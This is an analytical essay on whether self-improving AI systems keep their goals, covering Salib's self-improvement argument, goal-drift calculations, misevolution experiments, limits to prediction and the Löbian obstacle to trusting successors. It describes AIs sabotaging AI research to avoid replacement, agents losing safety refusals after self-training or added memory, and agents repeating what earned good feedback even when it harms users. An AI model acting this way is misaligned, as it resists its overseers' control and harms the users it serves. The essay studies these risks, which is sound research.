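An agent that protects its goals might decide not to build a successor if it can't be sure the successor will share them. The economist Joshua Gans modelled a version of this idea, and the law professor Peter Salib later developed it at greater length in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). Salib argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that made it for the same reasons it would threaten people. He says that words like "fear" can be read as metaphors here, because the argument applies to any system that acts as if it had reasons.

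Salib gives the example of an AI that makes paper clips, AI1, and a more capable successor, AI2. AI1 could copy its objective into AI2, but the two would be rivals if the objective credited each system only for its own clips. Salib expects most objectives to be of this kind, because a system that was rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a clip would learn very little.

AI1 could try to avoid this by having both systems train on the same score, but systems don't always learn the goal that their training rewards. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI received a reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key. There were always more chests than keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys. Similarly, AI1 may have learned to value bending metal into clips, while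 AI2 finds that casting is more efficient and learns to value that. AI2 would make more clips, but AI1 would see this as wasting metal. AI1 also can't simply copy its real goal to AI2, because that goal is spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, recognising that an improved system might have different goals, and aligning an improved system, which means making it share one's own goals. He expects recognition to come first, since most people understand the danger and GPT-4 could explain it. Improvement would come second, because few people can do it, and alignment last, because nobody has solved it. An AI that gained the abilities in that order would hold off on improving itself until it had solved alignment. Salib therefore predicted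 that AI ability would plateau at roughly human level, at least if the AIs get to decide. He thinks orders in which alignment comes earlier are less dangerous than they look, because alignment would then be easy enough for people to solve too.

If Salib is right and the AI makes the decisions, the chain of versions either stops or continues with the same goals. The goals would drift only if the versions failed to see the risk, misjudged it or had no say in the decisions.

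Salib, posting as petersalib on the AI Alignment Forum, argued that an AI that edits its own code may lose its old goals, and that the edited system would then want to keep its new ones and not change back. He was responding to the objection that such an AI isn't creating a rival, because there is only one system throughout. His reply that the method makes no difference seems right.

The objection that some improvements carry little risk is harder to answer. Faster chips don't change a system's learned goals, and a system with a simple, explicit goal might be able to verify a change to its algorithms. Salib accepts that better hardware is a fairly safe way for a system to improve itself, though building a chip factory would be hard to hide, and a system running much faster might develop new priorities.

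Others think the benefits will outweigh the danger. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Whether an AI should build a successor depends on both the size of the gain and the chance that the successor shares its goals. Suppose a successor would achieve three times as much as version 0 if it shared version 0's goals, and nothing of value otherwise. Version 0 should then build it if the chance of shared goals is greater than one in three. For a tenfold gain, the chance need only exceed one in ten. If a successor with other goals would undo version 0's work, the required chance is higher. Salib gives reasons to think the chance is low, but his argument for refusal also requires the gain to be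 too small to compensate.

Version 0 may not have the option of staying as it is. Salib notes that people usually stop running old models once they have better ones, and suggests this would give AIs a reason to sabotage AI research. It could equally give them a reason to build their own successors before people replace them, since a successor with an imperfect copy of their goals might be better for them than one designed by someone else.

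For now, developers decide whether a model works on the next one, and they would probably replace a model that refused with one that agreed. This would favour versions that are indifferent to whether their goals survive. GPT-4's ability to explain the danger when asked is also weak evidence that a model would act on it, since some people who can explain the risks of smoking still smoke.

### How errors accumulate

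Even a small risk of losing the original goals at each step can matter over many versions, but how much depends on how the risks at different steps are related. The following calculations use invented rates and treat each version's goals as either intact or lost.

Suppose first that each modification has an independent 1% chance of destroying the original goals, and that nothing ever restores them. The chance that they survive n modifications is 0.99ⁿ, which is about one half after 69 modifications and 36.6% after 100. The risks might be independent if each version wrote new planning code and sometimes made a mistake unrelated to earlier ones.

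Suppose that all the versions make changes using a shared component that none of them ever rewrites, such as a copying routine, and that there is a 1% chance this component has a flaw. If the flaw exists, it destroys the goals at the first step, and if it doesn't, every step is safe. The chance that the goals survive is then 99% after one step and still 99% after a thousand. Someone who saw the goals survive ten steps could be confident about the next ten thousand, which would be a serious error if each step carried its own separate risk.

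In the third case, the 1% risk at each step is independent again, but a version with corrupted goals has a 20% chance of repair at every step. If c is the share of corrupted versions, then from one step to the next

c_new = 0.8c + 0.01(1 − c)

The share stops changing when the losses balance the repairs, at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20), or about 4.8%.

| Assumption | Intact after 10 steps | Intact after 100 steps | Intact after 1,000 steps |
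|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses, no repair | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| One shared flaw | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Independent losses, 20% chance of repair | 95.7% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

Repair needs a reliable record of the original goals and someone or something able to act on it. An archive of old versions could supply the record. But Omohundro and Everitt's reasoning implies that a capable version with new goals will protect them as firmly as version 0 protected the old ones. Suppose repair has the 20% chance of working only in the step right after a loss, and the corrupted version successfully resists after that. About 45% of chains are then intact after 100 steps, which is not much better than with no repair. In this example, how long repair remains possible matters more than how likely it is at any one step.

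If version 1 has lost version 0's goals, both branches made from it, 2a and 2b, will start without them. Two branches that behave alike may therefore have inherited the same fault, and comparing them with each other would not reveal it.

Real goals can weaken, gain exceptions or apply only in some situations, so they are rarely either fully intact or entirely lost. It takes experiments to find out whether such changes happen.

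### Safety loss in self-evolving agents

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean an agent changing itself in ways that lead to unintended and harmful behaviour. Using models available in 2025, they tested agents that changed their model weights, memory, tools or workflow.

To study changes to the weights, the researchers examined models with 7 or 14 billion parameters trained by Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. All of the models scored lower on safety tests after this training than before it. The researchers also ran the training themselves on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, measuring safety every 10 steps, and the scores fell gradually. Another agent, which had trained itself to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing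 websites.

Changes to a coding agent's memory made it refuse far fewer harmful requests, even though its weights stayed the same. Shao and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through SWE-bench Verified three times and write down strategies from its experience. When these strategies were added to its prompt, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor produced a successful attack.

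They also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave an agent a record of past actions, the feedback on them, and a new request. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated what had earned good feedback even though it now harmed the user or the business. A service agent offered refunds nobody had asked for. A medical agent, having learned that reassurance earned good ratings, told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. As with the keys and chests, the agent followed something that had accompanied success in the past.

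Agents that made or borrowed tools had security problems. They created and reused tools with possible security holes in over 76% of cases, and they failed to reject malicious tools from outside nearly 93% of the time. These failures are better described as carelessness than as a change of goals, since an agent can install dangerous software while trying to do what its user wants.

The same doubt applies in part to the other results. A refusal rate measures behaviour, and a model may refuse less because notes about fixing software make every request look like routine programming. The 40 cases came from researchers looking for this problem, so they can't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. The gradual fall over 200 training steps is better evidence of drift, because it followed the same models over time. But it comes from small models, and from training that rewarded success at coding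 but not safety. A company that added safety examples at each round would be closer to the case with repair.

### Restoring the self-description

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether restoring an agent's written self-description is enough to correct an agent that has drifted. The paper divides an agent into five layers: the model's original training, its later safety training, its written self-description, its memory, and any changes the agent makes to its own weights. The self-description is easy to read and usually the easiest layer to restore. People can read the memory too, but it is harder to tell how it will affect a decision, and altered weights are harder still to interpret. Tallam worries that a series of small, reasonable updates could add up to behaviour that nobody approved.

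The experiment used GPT-4.1-mini as the agent and GPT-4.1 as the judge. The baseline self-description told the agent to be careful and open about uncertainty, and an edited version told it to be brief and decisive. In two of the four conditions, the agent also had memories from conversations in which users repeatedly asked for fast answers with few caveats. The agent gave advice on five difficult decisions, such as whether to install a security patch that might break a customer's system. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 7.

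| Condition | Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Baseline | None | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | None | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Requests for speed | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Restored | Baseline | Requests for speed | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Restoring the self-description did not restore the behaviour. Tallam calculates the share of the change that remained as

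(5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

so about two-thirds of the shift in style survived. The result depends on which score goes into the formula. Thoroughness gives 0.94, and a further score for how strongly the answers favoured immediate action gives 0.65. All of them point in the same direction, but with five tasks, one family of models and one automated judge, none is precise. Tallam describes the evidence as preliminary.

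The experiment also did not include an agent that collected the same memories while it still had the baseline self-description. Without that comparison, it is impossible to tell whether the temporary edit had a lasting effect or the agent was following the users' remembered requests. Someone who has repeatedly asked an assistant to keep things short would expect it to continue doing so, regardless of its self-description. If the agent was following such requests, it had not drifted from its purpose, but a company relying on the self-description to guarantee cautious advice would still have a problem.

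Deleting the memories as well would have recreated the control condition, because the model's weights never changed. An agent that has retrained its own weights can be reset only if someone has kept a copy of the old ones.

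## Why exact prediction fails and what it leaves predictable

Even if every version kept the goals of version 0, the chain could still be hard to predict. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) distinguish three obstacles to prediction: chaos, in which nearly identical starting points lead to very different results; questions about programs that no algorithm can answer; and computations whose results nobody can get faster than by running them. Writers on AI add that a system may be cleverer than whoever is trying to predict it. These obstacles stop different predictors and leave different things predictable.

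### Sensitivity to the starting point

A one-line rule can produce chaos. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and keep applying the rule to the result. Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.84, 0.5376, 0.99434496. Starting from 0.300001, it looks almost the same at first, and after ten steps both sequences are at about 0.043. After fifteen steps they are at 0.18 and 0.15, and after twenty at 0.94 and 0.03. On average, each step doubles the gap, and twenty doublings multiply it by about a million. Knowing the start a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps.

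The sequence's long-run behavior is much easier to predict. From almost any starting point, it spends about 20% of its time below 0.1, 20% above 0.9, and only 6% between 0.45 and 0.55. (The share of time below any value x is (2/π) arcsin √x.) A forecaster who can't predict the value at step 1,000 can still give accurate odds that it will fall in a given range.

Chaos limits prediction when forecasters know the starting state imperfectly. An engineer can copy a program's starting bits exactly, and if every run used the same inputs and random numbers and did its arithmetic in the same order, version 0 would produce the same version 1 every time. Outside forecasters don't have the bits, though, and even the designers don't know in advance what the system will receive from users and new data.

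Training a neural network can also magnify tiny differences. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that extremely small changes early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that an early change of size 10⁻⁷ to the weights of one of two identical networks could lead to a substantial "loss barrier" between them later, meaning that networks with weights partway between the two perform worse than either. Both papers report that the sensitivity fades as training continues. If a laboratory starts each successor from random weights, training goes through the sensitive phase every time, so the laboratory can't predict which weights it will get. It may still predict the successor's test scores accurately, because networks with different weights can perform equally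 well.

### No test that works for every program

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone wrote a tester that could do this. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the tester on its own code and does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The tester would be wrong about this second program whichever answer it gave.

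In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't, so "never gives a harmful answer" counts. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the existential-risk research centre CSER, illustrates this with a program that runs another program and then, if that one ever stops, does something unsafe. A perfect safety checker for this program would also reveal whether the other one stops, which no checker can do in general. Rice's theorem covers only the results of computations, not how many steps they take. The explainer *Rice's theorem* notes that anyone can find out whether a program stops within five steps by running it for five steps.

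CSER was replying to Alfonseca and colleagues, who had argued from these results that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent AI. CSER answered that the theorems rule out a method that works for all programs but allow a proof about a particular program. Mathematicians have no procedure that settles every statement, yet they can prove Pythagoras' theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues had also assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as parts of itself, and CSER replied that designers could build it not to. The reply concerns what is possible in principle, and CSER accepts that complicated programs will often have unforeseen consequences.

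*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build a program that people can check. Designers start with components proven to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. In one design, a second program judges each output and replaces any it rejects with an acceptable default. This works for any model that is certain to finish computing its output, although someone still has to write a good judge. The guarantee can fail when the model runs in a loop, as it does in an agent, because the judge evaluates single outputs and the loop may never end. The paper suggests adding a counter that stops the system after a fixed number of steps.

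Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could test every state a machine can be in. This is little help in practice, because a megabit of memory has about 2^1,000,000 possible states.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) represents self-modification as a rule that turns any program into its successor. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its safety status will carry over to that successor. He points out that this result is Rice's theorem applied to the property of staying safe, not an additional barrier.

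He then concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting safety certificate, but this does not follow. His proof assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, so it does not apply to a rule that always preserves safety. For example, an AI could add one answer to a table every day while a fixed judge checks everything it outputs. What it computes would keep changing, but it would remain safe by the judge's standard. A proof about this one chain of programs also doesn't need to cover every possible program.

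### Computations without a shortcut

Finding out what a program does may take as long as running it, even if we have its exact code and know that it will stop. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, called this computational irreducibility. His standard examples are elementary cellular automata, which consist of a row of black and white cells and a rule that sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. If the first row has one black cell, the pattern is at most 2n + 1 cells wide by row n, so computing every row up to that point can take roughly n² operations. Rule 158 produces simple repeating patterns, so a program can write row n directly in time proportional to n. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten, 2011) notes that nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule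 30.

Zwirn and Delahaye call a function f irreducible if every program that computes f(n) for all n must produce along the way, in order, data from which f(1) through f(n − 1) can be computed with little extra time. The extra time per value must become negligible compared with the average time per step of the fastest step-by-step program. They reject as too strict a definition that requires every program to go through exactly the same steps as the system, because a program could compute a slightly altered version of every step and correct only the last one. They prove that if f is irreducible, no program that computes every f(n) can be faster than the fastest step-by-step program by more than a constant factor.

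Nobody has yet proved that a specific function meets this definition. The candidates include Rule 30, the nth prime number and the chaotic map 4x(1 − x). A chaotic system can still have a shortcut. For this map, the textbook formula xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀) gives a rounded value for step n without computing the steps in between. The map can therefore be irreducible only for its exact values, whose number of digits doubles at every step. The formula does not help when the starting value is known imprecisely, because the factor 2ⁿ magnifies the error.

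Irreducibility would affect everyone, including designers with the complete code, but it only limits how quickly they can predict the result. Someone with a copy of the system, the same inputs and a computer ten times as fast would see the result in a tenth of the time.

It may also be enough to predict less detail. After n steps from a single black cell, the Rule 30 pattern is exactly 2n + 1 cells wide, whatever the pattern inside it. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for less obvious regularities by coarse-graining, which treats groups of neighbouring cells as single, larger cells. They needed a rule for the larger cells that gave the same result whether they grouped the starting row and ran the new rule, or ran the original automaton and then grouped its cells. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics,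 mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) reports that coarse-graining turned Rule 110 into a much simpler, predictable system. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so even a system with undecidable details can have predictable large-scale features.

The method does not always work so well. Zenil and colleagues write that it reveals little about Rule 30, and that nobody can establish in general that a coarse prediction will hold for every starting row and any number of steps. The predictable features may also not be the ones people care about. For a chain of AI versions, the method might predict electricity use or total code length, but not whether the system will cause harm.

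### Predicting a more capable system

Yampolskiy (2019) gives a proof by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could do so could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which is by definition more intelligent than any person.

This argument is persuasive about an unaided person. But an engineer who ran an exact copy of the system on a faster machine would know its next decision without being able to work it out, just as a cheat can play excellent chess by copying a computer's moves. The contradiction disappears if we count the engineer and the copy as one intelligent system. The argument is also only about predicting all of the system's decisions. Some may be easy to predict, such as a superhuman chess player's move when only one is legal. Yampolskiy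 accepts that people can still do better than random guessing.

He also accepts that they might predict an overall outcome with some confidence. His proof relies on the fact that anyone who can predict a move can also play it, but a person can know an outcome without knowing how to reach it. Correctly predicting that Deep Blue will win does not make a weak player any better at chess. So even if nobody can predict every action, it does not follow that nobody can predict the outcome.

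The argument does apply to outcomes that contain the solution to a problem. People may predict that an AI will prove a certain theorem, but anyone who could predict the whole proof would have proved the theorem themselves. It may be easy to predict that version 2a will plan better than version 1, but predicting its planning code line by line would mean writing it. So later designs are about as hard to predict as single actions.

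Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be completely safe. This assumes that people must predict everything a system will do to be sure it will never do a particular thing. If a chess program's only connection to the world is a board that rejects illegal moves, its designers know it will never play an illegal move, even though they can't predict which legal moves it will play. It is much harder to set such a limit on a system that writes software or talks to people.

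Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who makes a similar point about the laws of physics, which exclude some futures whatever an AI decides. He also quotes a comment on Vinge by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who went further. Bostrom suggested that superintelligent systems would rearrange the world to suit their values, so someone who knew the values of the first one's builders might be able to predict what the world would eventually look like. This would require the values to pass intact from the builders to the first system, and then to every later version.

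### Knowing the result but not the moves

Bostrom's suggestion is an example of Vingean uncertainty on a very large scale. Arbital's article explains the idea with a chess thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a forecaster assigns a probability to every legal move. Another player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. In any given position, the forecaster has the same expectations about both players' next moves, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

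The forecaster also reacts in opposite ways to surprising moves from the two players. If Deep Blue plays a move she considered unlikely, it has probably found something she missed, and she should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has probably made a mistake. She reacts differently because she knows how each player chooses its moves. Deep Blue looks for moves that lead to a win, but she doesn't have the computing power to work out which moves those are.

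To forecast that Deep Blue will win, an observer must know that it is trying to win and that it plays better than its opponent. If its programmers had secretly made it try to lose, it would lose with equal skill, and the forecast would be wrong. In very simple games, even the moves can be predictable. Good players already know perfect play in noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could not play it any better than they do.

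As an AI modifies itself, it can become more capable while its goal becomes less certain. Suppose, with invented figures, that version 0 certainly has a given goal and a 70% chance of achieving it. By version 100, a system that still had that goal would have a 99% chance of achieving it. But if each modification carries an independent 1% risk of losing the goal, the chance that it has survived is only 36.6%. If a version with other goals would never bring about the same result, the forecast probability of that result falls from 70% to about 36%. Someone who knew nothing about what had happened to the goal could not make this forecast.

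Some predictions do not depend on the final goal. In Arbital's example, people find a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could infer that the pipes keep their shape for a reason and that the cables carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the machine is for. Similarly, a capable version 2b would probably try to obtain energy and computing power whether or not it had kept version 0's goal. This might be enough to justify precautions, but it is not enough to predict what 2b would eventually do with those resources.

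### Whether self-modification adds anything

In principle, self-modification adds no new kind of unpredictability. A program that rewrites itself behaves exactly like a fixed program that reads the current version from memory, carries out its instructions and stores any changes. Turing's and Rice's theorems already apply to that fixed program.

A closed chain can have a short description. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, study deterministic systems whose state at any time follows from their rule, their starting state and the time. The rule, version 0 and the number 1,000,000 (about 20 bits) are enough to specify version 1,000,000 of such a chain. In his 2015 paper, Yampolskiy reports a related proof by Matt Mahoney that the information in version n can grow at most in proportion to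 log n. This bound does not apply to an AI that keeps receiving data from outside. Even when a chain has a short description, computing a later version from it can take an enormous amount of computation. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also prove that if such a system keeps growing in complexity without large setbacks, it must be undecidable. Their measures of complexity give low scores to random strings, so a system can't meet this condition just by producing noise.

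In practice, self-modification can make the ordinary sources of unpredictability compound. A slightly different random number in version 0 may lead it to choose a different first change, which gives version 1 different options. But differences can also shrink. In Flint's program for finding the square root of 2, the error shrinks by about 1.6% at each step once the estimate is close to the answer. In the chaotic map, the gap doubles on average. A chain of versions could behave either way, depending on whether its tests correct differences or amplify them.

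Yampolskiy points out that a proof of safety applies only to particular source code, so someone must redo it after each rewrite, though he suspects that this will be easier for a slightly modified program than for a completely new one. He also worries that bugs that do no visible harm at first could accumulate over generations until a version misjudges the quality of its successors. From then on, the system would be using a faulty test to select changes.

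A chain of self-modifications can go wrong even if the test that screens each change has no bugs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) uses a construction like Turing's to prove that no automatic "gate" can accept every improvement and reject everything else. For every gate, there is a candidate change that performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Adding randomness to the gate does not solve the problem, and hiding its code only makes such a candidate harder to find. A gate can sort candidates correctly if it considers a limited number of them and runs each for a limited time, but this guarantee covers only what the time-limited test measures.

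Moser and colleagues show how this can go wrong over several versions. Suppose there are ten tasks and the test counts only those a program solves within the time limit. Version 0 solves all ten, but too slowly for any to count. Each new version solves one more task quickly and loses the ability to solve another.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Test score | True score |
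|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate correctly accepts every change by its own standard, but the number of tasks the system can solve falls by half. This can happen without any version cheating or changing its goal. Someone who saw only the test scores would predict further improvement and be wrong about the true score at every step. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss. They do not say how fast the gap between the test score and the true score could grow if the system learned when to expect the longer tests.

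## What a version can establish about a smarter successor

Under Vinge's principle, version 0 has to approve a more capable version 1 without knowing exactly what it will do. According to Arbital, a formal argument for building version 1 must therefore mention its actions only inside quantifiers, the logical phrases "for every" and "there is". Version 0 has to argue that every action version 1 takes will be safe, because it can't list the actions in advance, such as compressing one file and moving another, and show that each is safe.

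Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* defines the term as reasoning about a thinking system whose exact outputs the reasoner can't predict. The system can be the reasoner itself. For example, a chess program that models its own thinking should think about a move for another minute only if it expects the extra thoughts to help it win, but it can't predict what those thoughts will be. Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable if it already thinks the way it would want to think.

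### An agent that acts only on proofs

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied an agent that acts only on proofs. Such an agent "tiles" if it can build a successor of its own kind, which can build another, and so on, like identical tiles covering a floor. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, trust here means being able to prove that the later agents' conclusions will be true.

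Suppose version 0 has the goal G that a user's files stay intact. It reasons in a theory T, a set of axioms about arithmetic, programs and its surroundings. It takes an action b only after finding a proof in T that b leads to G, written b → G. Version 1 will find proofs faster, but it will use the same theory and the same rule. Version 0 can build version 1 only if T proves that this leads to G, and the natural argument has four steps:

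1. Version 1's code lets it take an action b only after it finds a proof in T of b → G.
2. So if version 1 takes b, then T proves b → G.
3. Whatever T proves is true, so b really does lead to G.
4. This holds for every b, so the files stay intact whatever version 1 does.

Version 0 can't complete step 3. If □φ means "T proves φ", version 0 needs T to prove □φ → φ, with b → G in place of φ, for every action b. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 how rarely this is possible:

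If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". In words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T already proves φ. The theorem applies to any theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list.

Now let b be the action of erasing the disk. Step 3 requires T to prove that if T proves erasing the disk keeps the files intact, then erasing it really does keep them intact. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that erasing the disk keeps the files intact, so version 0's own rule would permit the erasure. The same argument applies to every action, so if T supported step 3 for all of them, version 0's rule would permit all of them. If T is accurate, step 3 is true, but version 0 can't prove it. People can accept it because they don't have to reason inside T.

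Löb's proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Logicians can construct such a sentence for any φ. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. If T proves ψ, then it also proves that it proves ψ, and from these it proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ. With the assumption, this gives □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ. T therefore proves □ψ, and so φ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that if φ is a contradiction, the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a theory that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

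This result is called the Löbian obstacle. Moser and colleagues describe the work on it as a search for ways to reason about successors without inconsistency or conservatism. Version 0 would become inconsistent if it adopted step 3 as an axiom about its own theory, and would be too conservative if it refused every successor whose actions it couldn't check individually.

Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. *Math for AI safety* describes FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. When two copies play each other, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. This is □φ → φ, where φ is "both cooperate", so by Löb's theorem they do cooperate. Copies that search only for proofs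 up to a certain length also cooperate if the limit is high enough. The implication holds because the programs act on the proof, whereas proving something about a disk has no effect on the disk. Versions 2a and 2b might therefore be able to guarantee a joint decision even though neither could prove that the other's reasoning is always right.

### Trust that weakens with each generation

Version 0 can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory than its own. Let T₀ be the original theory, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. A version that reasons in T₁ can complete step 3 for a successor that uses T₀. T₂ is T₁ plus the axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true, and so on.

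| Version | Theory it reasons in | Successors it can approve by this argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | T₃ | Those that reason in T₂ |
| 1 | T₂ | Those that reason in T₁ |
| 2 | T₁ | Those that reason in T₀ |
| 3 | T₀ | None |

Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand generations, but the designers would have to choose the number in advance. Each successor would also be able to prove less than its predecessor, even though the system is supposed to be improving.

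An endless series of theories, each proving the next one sound, would remove the limit, but each theory would also have to prove something false about ordinary numbers. This follows from the Procrastination Theorem, which Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong found and Yudkowsky wrote up after a MIRI workshop in December 2013. It shows that the theories in such a series can be true only of "nonstandard" number systems, which contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on).

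### The procrastination paradox

Suppose every version in an endless chain wants someone to press a button eventually, and it doesn't matter when. Each version can press the button or leave it to its successor, and each fully trusts its successor's proofs. Version 0 reasons that version 1 will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will, so version 0 can leave it alone. Every later version can reason the same way. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes how they all trust that some future agent will act, and nobody ever presses the button. Every version has proved the false statement that someone will eventually press it, even though each step looked reasonable. In a nonstandard number system, the statement could still be true, because the press could happen at a step that comes after all the ordinary ones.

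One commenter on the post finds the paradox hard to take seriously, because infinite situations seem unlikely and many reasoning methods fail in them. A chain with a known last version avoids the paradox, because that version has no successor to leave the button to. Discounting can also help. If pressing the button at step t is worth 0.9ᵗ, pressing it at step 0 is worth 1 and leaving it to a later version is worth at most 0.9. Real chains of versions will end, but perhaps nobody will know in advance which version is the last. If each version leaves a slow safety test to its successor, the test may never happen.

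A weaker kind of trust can continue forever without this problem. Fallenstein constructed an endless series of true theories in which each proves only that the next is consistent. This is enough for some goals that require something never to happen. If version 1's theory proved that its program would never delete a file, but the program deleted one at step 500, the theory could also prove the deletion by following the program for 500 steps, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore can't prove a false claim of this kind. It can still prove the false claim that someone will eventually press a button, because no finite number of steps without a press proves that nobody ever will.

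Another repair, parametric polymorphism, lets all the versions use the same theory. The theory contains a number κ (kappa) whose value the axioms don't fix. If κ is above zero and the theory proves a statement about κ, version 0 may conclude that the statement is true of κ − 1. Suppose the goal is that no file disappears in the next κ steps. Version 1 will act only on proofs that this goal will be met, so version 0 can conclude that no file will disappear during the first κ − 1 steps after version 1 takes over. Version 0's own step is also safe, which makes κ safe steps in total, as the goal requires. Löb's theorem doesn't block this argument, because the statement version 0 trusts is always one step weaker than the one version 1 proved.

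According to a reply in the discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, the chain need not end with some version discovering that κ has run out, because no version ever discovers anything about κ and each can always build another of its kind. The drawback is that no version can turn a guarantee for κ steps into one that lasts forever. Someone outside the theory can show by induction that the guarantee holds for every ordinary value of κ, but the versions can't use that argument.

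Researchers are still working on the logical problem. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) considers a program that accepts provably safe successors but fails to prove itself safe. The paper makes a small change that restores the program's trust in itself.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle. Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning (recounted in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025). Roughly, an agent can believe that claims it considers 99% likely are usually true without having to consider any particular claim 99% likely.

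Paul Christiano and colleagues, also in 2013, described how a system can hold consistent beliefs about its own probabilities. If the system gives a statement a probability strictly between two values, it is certain that the probability lies between them. It can't always be certain of the exact probability, and this slight imprecision prevents self-referential sentences from producing contradictions. But Demski and colleagues note that the system is not computationally feasible.

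In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction, a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats these probabilities as prices in a betting market. The usual test of rational belief requires that no bookmaker who knows only what you know can offer you a set of bets that you would accept but are certain to lose money on. This is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who had worked out every consequence of your axioms could always beat you. Logical induction instead requires that no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

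A logical inductor trusts its later beliefs in the following sense. Suppose it gives a probability of about 10% to the claim that the billionth digit of π is 7. On the assumption that it will later give this claim a probability above 99%, it already considers the claim at least about 99% likely. It doesn't need to know what it will conclude, so this trust is compatible with Vinge's principle.

The guarantee is approximate and applies only in the long run, and Demski and colleagues point out that the inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. It also covers the same inductor after more calculation, not a successor with a new design. Trusting a system's beliefs doesn't settle whether to trust its actions. The inductor also can't reason directly about all of its current beliefs, because at any time it has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement listing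 all of those probabilities would be much longer than any it has yet considered.

### Demski, Hsia and Rapoport on trust

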